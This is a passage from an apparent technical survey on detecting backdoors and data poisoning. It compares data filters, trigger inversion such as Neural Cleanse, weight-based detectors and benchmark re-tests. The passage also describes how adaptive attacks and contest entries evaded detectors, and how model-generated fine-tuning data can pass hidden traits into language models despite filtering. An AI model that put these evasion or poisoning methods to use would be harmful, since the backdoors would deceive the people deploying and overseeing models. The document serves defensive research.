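Poison is also harder to detect when the data is continually refreshed. Tran and colleagues found that their method did not work on raw images, because the trigger's signal was too weak until a network had learned to amplify it. A scan that uses last month's network may therefore miss a trigger that first appears in this month's data, and each refresh may require retraining the network before scanning. An attacker can also add a few examples at a time, leaving little poison in any one batch. Legitimate changes in the data, such as a new product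 or a sudden wave of one kind of malware, can look suspicious too.

### When poison does not separate

Even with good labels and a fixed dataset, methods that use representations fail if the representations of poisoned and clean examples are close together. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could cause this while controlling only a small part of the data and having no influence over training. They designed two adaptive attacks and compared them with six existing ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images to plant each backdoor. The table includes SPECTRE, a later and stronger method in the same family as spectral signatures.

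| Detector | Detection rate on six existing attacks | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

After SPECTRE filtered the data and the team retrained the network, the two attacks still succeeded on 69% and 95% of triggered images. SPECTRE worked as designed, but the separation it relies on had mostly disappeared.

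The attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150, and someone who already knew which images were poisoned could still measure a difference between them and the clean ones. Qi and colleagues therefore leave open whether an attacker who controls only data can make poisoned images completely indistinguishable from clean ones. The fall from 96% to 7% is still a serious problem for a company, which could not have predicted it by looking at a high detection rate on existing attacks.

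Separation can also fail without an adaptive attacker. Activation clustering caught none of the poison in two of the six existing attacks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that representations separate poorly on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. But Tran and colleagues had removed examples with single-pixel triggers from the same dataset, so the kind of trigger alone does not determine whether separation works.

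In a clean-label attack from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of 100 poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers specified which class to search and let the detector flag 135 images. Picking 135 images from that class at random would have found about 15 of the poisoned ones. When the direction of greatest variation is unrelated to the poison, unusual clean images can get the highest scores, and the filter then does worse than chance.

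### Can anything distinguish a trigger from a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic objection that no detector can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the attack or the clean data. To illustrate, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels correct. A network trained on the altered dataset tended to label pictures of other things as cats when someone added a hat.

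An honest photographer could have supplied the same pictures as an attacker, since some people put hats on cats. A detector that has only the dataset must return the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. More computing power or a better algorithm would not help, because the dataset lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

An attacker may not need to tamper with the data, because a model can learn trigger-like weaknesses, called natural backdoors, from ordinary data. For example, adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers can push a CIFAR-10 network towards "deer". When *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to images with natural triggers, the images' scores overlapped with those of clean images,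 and many entirely clean sets looked more suspicious.

Every detector therefore relies on some assumption that an attacker can try to break. Qi and colleagues broke the assumption that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones. Some other detectors assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones, but in a clean-label attack they may. Certified training assumes that features common in the clean data are enough for good accuracy, but real datasets also contain rare examples that matter.

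As a way forward, Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder for an attacker to break: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with some feature, when k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is how much one more such example helps:

**s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)**

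A working backdoor must be strong at some point as poisoned examples are added to the training data, because the model does not respond to the trigger when there are none and responds reliably when all of them are present. A natural feature stronger than the backdoor would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so it is reasonable for a detector to flag that feature first.

Because the researchers did not know in advance which feature to measure, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much the presence of each training image affects the prediction for every other. Poisoned images strengthen the predictions for one another, so the algorithm searches for the group in which this mutual effect is strongest. Its AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across eight attack settings. After the researchers removed the most suspicious images and retrained,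 accuracy on triggered images was 83–85% in every setting, up from as low as 11%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures left accuracy on triggered images below 35% in three of the eight settings.

The assumption failed in one setting, where the dataset contained so much poison that training on half of it taught a model the backdoor completely. One more poisoned image then made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller random subsets fixed this, but a defender would have to realise that it was necessary.

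Training 100,000 networks is feasible for a small model on CIFAR-10 but not for a large language model. The proposal also changes the goal from finding what an attacker planted to finding whatever would be easiest to exploit. That is sensible for safety, but a company may delete useful pictures of tennis balls while a weaker planted trigger stays in the data. The original objection also applies only to detectors that have just the dataset. With a record of who supplied each picture, a detector could distinguish the honest photographer from the attacker even if their pictures were identical.

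### Data written by another model

Companies increasingly fine-tune models on text generated by other models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes picked up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and giving answers such as "Purrfect!"

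Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, but it generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, a company's exposure depends on how it fine-tunes as well as on where its data comes from.

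An attacker could poison data through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits by training on seemingly unrelated data the teacher wrote, such as lists of numbers. This is not itself a backdoor, since it needs no trigger. It would break the assumptions of most detectors in this section, because no single list is wrong and the teacher wrote all of them, so there is no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

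*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested defences against poisoned fine-tuning data that a teacher model had generated. Each attack concerned one subject. Two filters used word frequencies, two used a language model as a judge, and another defence paraphrased the data. The table gives the attack success rate for Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google, using the study's measure for the specific subject.

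| Subject | No defence | After filtering (range of four filters) | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 58% | 50–74% | 46% |
| Ronald Reagan | 98% | 86–96% | 70% |
| Stalin | 18% | 14–27% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 48% | 26–46% | 30% |

Paraphrasing helped in every case but did not stop any of the stronger attacks. The filters had little consistent effect, and for two subjects the attack sometimes worked better after filtering.

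Poisoned examples that read like good training data are also hard to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones from a collection of mathematics problems and tried three detectors of unusual text. Each detector was set to flag 2% of the examples, matching the true poisoning rate, which a company would not know. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. These were relevant, well-formed questions and answers with no harmful content, so a filter for unusual text had little to flag.

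## How do detectors judge a finished model?

A company that never receives the training data can still examine the model. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, note that a government agency may buy a model without the right to see its training set. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, say that TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, concentrated on detectors for finished models for much the same reason.

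Such a buyer has the model's parameters and usually a small validation set without the trigger. Detectors either search for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave (trigger inversion) or judge the model from statistics of its parameters, without running it on any input (weight analysis).

### Searching for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known form of trigger inversion. The reasoning is that a small patch can make a backdoored model classify almost any traffic sign as a speed limit, while a model without a backdoor would need a much larger change. For each label, the method therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to every image. A label that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious.

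Each candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying them to an image x gives

**x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ**

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern covers the pixel completely. For a label t, the method then solves

**minimise ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m| over m and Δ**

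across the buyer's clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and the loss ℓ is small when the model gives label t. The mask size |m| is the sum of all the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. Without this second term, the search could simply paint a speed-limit sign over the whole image. The number λ sets how heavily size counts, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

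The search produces one mask size per label, and the method then has to decide whether any of them is unusually small:

1. Find the median M of the mask sizes.
2. Find the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the mask sizes from M.
3. Give each label an anomaly index of **|size − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)**.
4. Flag any label whose mask is smaller than M and whose index is above 2.

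The constant 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose a classifier of small photographs has ten labels, with these invented mask sizes:

| Label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Car | 84 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Bird | 92 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Cat | 88 | 6 | 0.6 |
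| Deer | 80 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 96 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Frog | 16 | 66 | 6.4 |
| Horse | 86 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Ship | 74 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Truck | 78 | 4 | 0.4 |

The median size is 82 and the MAD is 7, so each index is the distance from the median divided by about 10.4. Only "frog" crosses the threshold. Medians help because one tiny mask hardly changes them. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give "frog" a score of only 2.8, because its own small mask would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation.

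In the same example, the method would miss the backdoor if the attacker's trigger were larger and the smallest mask for "frog" were 65, because the index for "frog" would then be 1.6. The method could also raise a false alarm on a clean model. If "frog" needed a mask of 70, but airplanes were so easy to recognise that a mask of 55 was enough, the index for "airplane" would be 2.6.

### What Neural Cleanse found

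Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, along with clean versions of them. Every backdoored model had a label with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they were not always copies of the attacker's:

| Model | Labels | Original trigger's mask size | Recovered trigger's mask size |
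|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the last two, whose attackers had designed the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. The search finds the smallest pattern that works, and a backdoor may respond to many patterns the attacker never used.

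The method also flagged 23 labels that the backdoor in the YouTube model did not target. Some such errors are likely when a model has many labels. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 of the model's 1,283 labels. Even with ten labels, about one clean model in five would have at least one label that far below the mean by chance. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) is therefore wrong to say that any model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. Mask sizes need not follow a normal distribution, and none of the clean models in the original tests crossed the threshold. But a company would need to test more than a few clean models to measure its false alarm rate.

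### What the search assumes about the trigger

Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger is small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square trigger on their traffic signs, the method stopped detecting it beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. In the YouTube model, which has more labels, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image. They explain that it normally takes a larger patch to send every image to one label when a model has more labels, so a large trigger can still be unusually small by comparison.

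Most labels must also be free of backdoors, because the median is supposed to describe a normal label. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs had separate backdoors, the anomaly index was no longer reliable. The search still recovered the triggers, so a person looking at the patterns could have noticed them.

Like STRIP, Neural Cleanse can miss a trigger that works only on certain kinds of image. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor in a digit classifier by searching each pair of original and target labels separately.

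Finally, earlier inversion methods need the trigger to be a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that these methods miss triggers such as a change of image style. A style change, such as a photo filter, alters each picture differently, so a mask and a single pattern cannot describe it.

Even when the trigger meets all these conditions, the search may stop at a mediocre patch that no small adjustment improves. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that this can make Neural Cleanse miss the kind of patch it was designed to find. The paper also gives an example of a misleading result. For a photo classifier with no backdoor in its "airplane" label, the search produced a "trigger" that looked like an airplane.

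Yang and colleagues propose a way to handle classes that are naturally easy to recognise. They use a few clean examples of each class to identify its ordinary features inside the network, then penalise candidate triggers that resemble those features. The search can then no longer succeed for "airplane" by drawing wings, but if "frog" has a backdoor, a trigger unrelated to frogs still works. They show that, in a simplified linear classifier, the penalty reduces the score of every normal class to zero while the backdoored class keeps a positive score. The argument requires that the trigger not be a combination of the target class's own features, so an attacker could weaken it by choosing a frog-like trigger for "frog". They report better detection on three sets of small images and promising results against an attack designed to defeat the method.

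### Looking for traces in the parameters

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of a model's parameters was no better than guessing at separating clean models from backdoored ones in a set of image classifiers from TrojAI. One might expect backdoored models to have larger parameters, because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. But when the researchers gave a standard learning algorithm the size of each layer's parameters separately, it classified 64% of unseen models correctly.

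They therefore let a program learn the difference from reference models, which are models already known to be clean or backdoored. The reference models must have the same architecture as the suspect model, meaning the same types of layers connected in the same way, with parameter blocks of the same sizes. The method then works as follows:

1. Choose the 25 tensors, or blocks of parameters, that best separate the clean reference models from the backdoored ones.
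2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that differences in overall scale matter less. If all the models started from one base model, also subtract that base model's parameters, so that the comparison concentrates on what fine-tuning changed.
3. If the models started from random parameters instead, sort the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest.
4. Try each number in those tensors as a detector by itself, and keep the 1,000 with the largest **|AUC − 0.5|**. A number that is reliably lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that is reliably higher.
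5. Fit a logistic regression, which turns the 1,000 numbers z into a probability that the model is backdoored: **p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))**. The reference models determine the values of w and b.

Sorting is necessary because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function when one stores three parameters as (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and the other as (0.9, 0.2, −0.5). A detector that compared them position by position would register differences that don't affect the output. After sorting, both become (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9).

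Sorting also discards each number's original position. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to keep their neurons in the same order, so for them that information is usually useful. On question-answering models, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

### How well the linear classifier worked

Huster and colleagues submitted one version of the detector, without sorting, to six TrojAI test rounds:

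| Task of the models | Architectures | Reference models in total | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images, round 10 | 2 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, round 11 | 3 | 288 | 0.99 |
| Finding objects in images, round 13 | 3 | 121 | 0.52 |
| Choosing actions in a simulated world, round 14 | 2 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about text, round 15 | 3 | 120 | 0.97 |
| Choosing actions in a simulated world, round 16 | 2 | 222 | 0.89 |

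These are strong results for a simple method that needs no images, text or guess about the trigger. The exception is round 13, where the test models had different data and triggers from the reference models, and the detector did barely better than chance.

The detector can tolerate some differences between the models it was trained on and the models it judges. In a smaller experiment with models that classify pictures of clothing, the team trained the detector on models with one kind of trigger and tested it on models with another. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. But the clean models in both sets came from the same training process, which a buyer may be unable to reproduce.

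The method generally needed about 50 reference models for each architecture, but with sorting, 20 were enough for the clothing classifiers. Many of the detectors performed poorly in a round of language tasks that provided only about 23 reference models for each combination of task and architecture. After the team added models from the test set, which was three times as large, the average AUC on a further set of models was 0.77.

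Requiring a matching architecture is also a practical problem. The detector can ignore a few tensors of different sizes, such as a final layer with a different number of labels, but if a supplier rearranges the layers, the buyer has no suitable model for comparison. Reese and colleagues warn that compression can change the parameters in ways that hide a backdoor or look like one. They also describe attacks that put the backdoor in the architecture, for example in a malicious component that combines a layer's outputs. Comparing ordinary parameters does not check such a component.

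### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest that tested both approaches against backdoors designed to be hard to detect. The organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers for the main detection task, half of them with backdoors. They built each backdoored network from a clean one, penalising changes that would make it look unusual. They also trained it to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger.

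Contestants received a third of the networks with the answers, and the organisers kept another third for the final test. In two further tasks, contestants knew the networks were backdoored. They had to identify the attacker's target label in one and locate the trigger in the other, which was scored by how much the predicted area overlapped the true one.

| Task | Neural Cleanse | Winning team |
|---|---|---|
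| Is the network backdoored? (AUC) | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Which label did the attacker choose? (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Where is the trigger? (overlap) | 6.6% | 28.4% |

The winning detection team calculated simple summary statistics for each layer's weights and trained simple predictors on them, which identified these backdoored networks almost perfectly. Even the best entry located the triggers poorly, so an engineer could have known that a network was backdoored without knowing what to look for in its inputs.

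In another part of the contest, teams tried to build backdoored digit classifiers that would evade three standard detectors. The best AUC that any of the three achieved fell from 0.941 on ordinary backdoored networks to 0.493 on the winning team's. The detectors had assumed that backdoored networks would differ from clean ones in certain measurable ways, and the attackers removed those differences. (The scoring rewarded AUCs below 0.5, which a defender could exploit by reversing the detector, so the fall looks slightly larger than it was.)

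In the final round, the organisers used another leading team's evasion method to make 1,000 digit classifiers. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.603 on them, but two teams reached 1.00 with new detectors. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a method that evades current detectors will not necessarily evade future ones. This is encouraging for defenders, but a company has to decide whether to deploy a model using the detectors available at the time.

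The near-perfect scores in the main task also depended on having about 250 labelled networks for each of the four image collections, all produced by the same process as the test networks. Someone buying a single model rarely has such a set. Neural Cleanse did much worse in the contest, but it needs no labelled models.

### What a scan costs

Trigger inversion takes longer when a model has more labels, because each label needs its own search. When Wang and colleagues tested the YouTube model on one graphics processor, each search averaged 14.6 seconds, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. They cut this to 1.3 hours by running a short search for every label, then finishing only the most promising searches and a random sample for comparison.

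Larger models and images make each search slower as well. A full scan of the 2,622-label face models, which had 16 layers instead of 8 and took much larger images, could take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per label. Searching every pair of labels for a trigger that works on only one kind of input takes far longer. The YouTube model has about 1.6 million pairs, which would take about nine months to search at 14.6 seconds each.

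Later methods save time by choosing where to search. K-Arm, which Reese and colleagues describe, searches one label at a time and favours labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. It sometimes picks another label at random, in case the patch for the attacker's label shrinks slowly at first. It reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that search every label fully. In one TrojAI model, the attacker's label needed a larger patch than many others until the fifth round of searching, so a scan that stopped earlier could have missed it.

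Models that find several objects in an image are even harder to scan, because the search must also cover which object to alter and where to put the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the programme's limit was ten minutes. A scanner built for this task took a few hundred seconds. On classifiers built from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) found that Neural Cleanse took six hours.

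A shortage of clean images can also limit detectors. *CLIP-Inspector* proposes an inversion method and recommends using it with at least 1,000 clean images, which need not come from the model's own task. With only 100, the success rate of the recovered triggers fell by 50–60%.

Weight analysis, by contrast, requires the company to obtain or train reference models before it scans anything. The linear classifier could require about 50 training runs, some with deliberately planted backdoors. After that, scanning a model takes a single calculation, and the number of labels hardly matters. Reese and colleagues report that a related detector, based on parameter statistics, took about ten minutes to evaluate all the malware-detection models in one round. It took 34 hours for a round of object-finding models because it calculated many more statistics.

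Model size affects detection accuracy as well as time. A larger model has more statistics that a detector could use, so the detector needs more reference models to avoid learning coincidental patterns. A larger model may also have spare capacity, so that a backdoor leaves fainter traces. Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, but they caution that differences between architectures may explain part of this.

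### What an engineer can do with the result

Trigger inversion gives an engineer a pattern to add to fresh images. The engineer can then measure how often the model changes its answer, and see whether the pattern looks like an arbitrary patch or an airplane. Reese and colleagues describe a tool called Ex-Ray that automates part of this judgement. It looks inside the network for natural differences between the two classes and dismisses triggers that rely on them. For example, if two people's faces differed only in the nose, a patch that turned one into the other by changing the nose would reflect that natural difference and would not be evidence of tampering. Adding Ex-Ray to Neural Cleanse improved accuracy by 25%.

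A recovered trigger also helps repair a model, which matters to a company that cannot easily replace it. Wang and colleagues added the recovered triggers to some clean images, kept the correct labels, and briefly retrained each model. Attack success rates fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points. Retraining on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93% in the four models with ordinary patch triggers.

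The linear weight classifier gives only a probability, without a trigger to test or the label at risk, so an engineer who doubts the result has little to investigate. Reese and colleagues describe a more specific form of weight analysis, which adds up the final-layer parameters for each label and looks for an unusually large total, since the model has to assign a wider range of inputs to the attacker's label than to the others. An unusually large total suggests which label to search first.

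Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones, so that a company would not have to spend days on every download. But the company would never run trigger inversion on a backdoored model that passed the screen, so it would have to set the screen's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

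## Do results on small image benchmarks hold on larger ones?

Researchers measured most of these detection rates on small images, such as handwritten digits, traffic signs and the photographs in CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues counted how often papers rely on such datasets, then re-ran a selection of published defences on larger ones. Most of the defences that worked on the small datasets failed on the largest. But nearly all of this evidence concerns whether a defence stops a backdoor from working. There is much less evidence on whether detectors still detect attacks on larger datasets.

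### What researchers test on

The 183 papers date from 2018 to 2025, and almost all come from nine leading conferences on security and AI. Most papers use three datasets, one to three types of network, and one to five attacks. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset. ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, appears in only about 20% of the papers.

The review gives two versions of its best-known figure. According to the introduction, over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. According to the conclusion, 73% were tested *only* on those two, which conflicts with the review's own finding that most papers use three datasets. The safer reading is that about three quarters of the papers use at least one of these small datasets, and many of them also use others.

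The range of attacks tested is also narrow. The most common are BadNets and Blended, which lays a faint picture over the whole image. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Most attacks are dirty-label and use visible triggers. The networks are usually ResNets. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

Papers often leave out what a company needs to know before using a defence. Only about 5% report running time, and fewer than half report clean accuracy. Most also don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor, which matters because most of the models a company checks will probably be clean.

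*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses results on CIFAR-100 to suggest that its defence could scale to datasets with more classes. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but the same number of images.

### What happened on ImageNet

Abad and colleagues re-tested 16 defences that have public code, each at its default settings. They used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), four network architectures and five attacks, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They also ran the defences with no attack. Of more than 3,000 experiments, 2,798 finished successfully, taking over 170 days of computing.

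The team measured the attack success rate and clean accuracy with 13 of the defences in place. With a good defence, the attack success rate is low and clean accuracy stays high. The table gives average results for eight of these defences at a poisoning rate of 1%. Without any attack or defence, average accuracy was about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: clean accuracy |
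|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| Scale-Up | 62.4% | 63.2% | 84.7% | 19.6% |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |

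(The averages leave out failed runs, so small differences between defences mean little.)

PDB and NAD had the best overall results on the two smaller datasets, including MNIST, but were among the worst defences on ImageNet. PDB plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's, and NAD retrains the model with help from a copy fine-tuned on clean data. On ImageNet, PDB did not finish and NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 labels.

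NAD's 50% attack success rate on ImageNet probably has little to do with the attack, because the rate was also 50% without poisoned data. Each ruined network likely gave every image the same label, which happened to be the attacker's target in about half of the runs.

Two of the five attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, succeeded on less than 2% of triggered ImageNet images even without a defence, so they can't be used to test defences there. The ImageNet results therefore concern only BadNets, Blended and WaNet (which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger).

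Some defences were too slow or used too much memory. PDB, AIBD and compatibility clustering did not finish within ten hours. Some ImageNet runs did not finish in 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

Defences also damaged models that nobody had attacked. On clean CIFAR-100 data, average accuracy was 69% with spectral signatures, 40% with I-BAU, 13% with Meta-Sift and less than 4% with AIBD. A trial on clean data may not reveal the damage a defence can do. ABL, which looks for examples that a network learns suspiciously fast, left ImageNet accuracy at about 70% when there was no attack, but accuracy fell to 0.2% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

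Results can also vary between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was usually stable, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. A paper that reports a single run may therefore overstate how well a defence usually works.

### The same poisoning rate means more poison per class

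Part of the collapse on ImageNet may come from how the experiments defined the poisoning rate. Suppose a dataset has K classes of equal size, and the attacker gives every poisoned image the same label, as is usual in dirty-label attacks. If r is the poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the attacker's class is about

**rK / (1 + rK)**

because that class has one K-th of the clean images but all of the poisoned ones.

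| Classes | Share at r = 0.5% | Share at r = 1% | Share at r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (MNIST, CIFAR-10) | 5% | 9% | 33% |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 1,000 (ImageNet-1K) | 83% | 91% | 98% |

Spectral signatures and Meta-Sift both assume that poisoned images are a minority within each class. That assumption would have been false on ImageNet at every poisoning rate in the re-test. When most images in a class carry the trigger, the clean ones are the outliers, and a filter for unusual images may remove them instead. The poor ImageNet result for spectral signatures could therefore be due to the number of classes, so it does not show that the method fails on large photographs.

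This also makes the attacks less realistic. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker's class would have about eleven times as many images as any other class in ImageNet, so a company could find it by counting labels. A careful attacker would add far fewer images, perhaps a few hundred, which is well below the lowest rate in the re-test. It is still unknown how well the defences would work against that attacker.

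### Why Meta-Sift did well on one dataset and badly on the other

Meta-Sift was the only defence in the re-test that kept accuracy high on ImageNet and also blocked the attacks. The model's accuracy there was roughly 66–80%, depending on the network, and at a poisoning rate of 1% the defence let through 0.2% of triggered images. On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift ruined the model's accuracy. Abad and colleagues report both results but do not explain the difference.

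The explanation may be how much the network had to learn from the images that Meta-Sift selected as probably clean. Zeng and colleagues found that the selection was reliable only up to about 5% of a dataset. That is 25 images per class in CIFAR-100, too few to learn 100 categories well, and about 64 per class in ImageNet, too few to train a network to 71% accuracy from scratch.

The ImageNet networks had therefore probably already learned the classes from an unpoisoned version of ImageNet. Starting from such a pretrained network is common. Training on the selected images would then only have had to preserve what the network had learned, whereas on CIFAR-100 the network would have had to learn a new set of labels from them.

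If this is right, the low attack success rate on ImageNet may not be due to Meta-Sift selecting clean images. A short training run on a few images might not teach a pretrained network the trigger even if some of those images were poisoned. On CIFAR-100, where the network had more to learn, the attack success rate with Meta-Sift rose from 8% at the lowest poisoning rate to 68% at the highest, so Meta-Sift was evidently selecting some poisoned images. Training the ImageNet networks on a random 5% of the data would help test this. If their attack success rate were nearly as low, Meta-Sift's selection would explain little of the ImageNet result.

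### A score for consistency across datasets

To measure how much a defence's results depend on the dataset, Abad and colleagues introduced the mean absolute difference score, or MADS. For one experiment, such as BadNets on ResNet-18 at a 1% poisoning rate, the calculation is:

1. Record the attack success rate A₁, A₂, … on each of the |D| datasets, with the defence in place.
2. Find their average, μ.
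3. Find the average distance from it, **(1/|D|) Σᵢ |Aᵢ − μ|**.

The defence's score is the average of this quantity over all experiments. Suppose the attack succeeds on 5% of triggered images in MNIST, 45% in CIFAR-100 and 95% in ImageNet. The mean is 48.3%, and the three rates differ from it by 43.3, 3.3 and 46.7 points, an average of 31.1 points.

A low score means only that the attack success rate is similar across datasets. A defence that let through 95% of triggered images on every dataset would score a perfect 0. Undefended ResNet-18 networks would also score well, at 8.4, with average BadNets success rates of 99.9%, 97.4% and 79.7% on the three datasets.

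The score also doesn't account for clean accuracy. The three defences with scores near zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet, the first two kept attack success low but had clean accuracies of about 15% and 2%, and PDB produced no results. A network that can no longer recognise images will rarely output the attacker's label, so its attack success will be consistently low. The score is useful for comparing defences only once each has been shown to work on every dataset.

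### Did the default settings cause the failures?

Abad and colleagues concede that default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are. A setting chosen for CIFAR-10 can be badly wrong for ImageNet, and an expert could often find a better one. But they reply that most papers report settings found by experiment and don't explain how to choose them for an unfamiliar case. A company that doesn't know whether it faces an attack, or which one, cannot keep adjusting a defence until the attack stops working.

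The reply is convincing for attack success but less so for clean accuracy, which a company can measure without knowing about the attack. A company would not deploy the NAD network with 0.1% accuracy. It would change the settings and try again, and might well succeed. BadExpert is more worrying because it kept ImageNet accuracy at about 77% and still let through 57% of triggered images. A company that measured only clean accuracy would see no reason to change the settings.

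The choice of papers and defences also limits the conclusions. The re-test covers only 16 of the 183 defences, and only on images. The review leaves out journals and other conferences, where better methods may have appeared.

### An independent comparison

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check on these results in *BackdoorBench*. They ran 11,492 evaluations, testing 16 defences against 12 attacks at five poisoning rates, with four networks and four datasets. Their largest dataset was Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes, so they tested on data larger than CIFAR but much smaller than ImageNet.

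They rate each defence by

**(fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2**

and count any rise as a fall of zero. A defence that cuts attack success from 98% to 3% and costs 3 points of accuracy scores 0.96. Doing nothing scores 0.5. This avoids the main weakness of MADS, because a defence gets little credit for stopping an attack by destroying the model.

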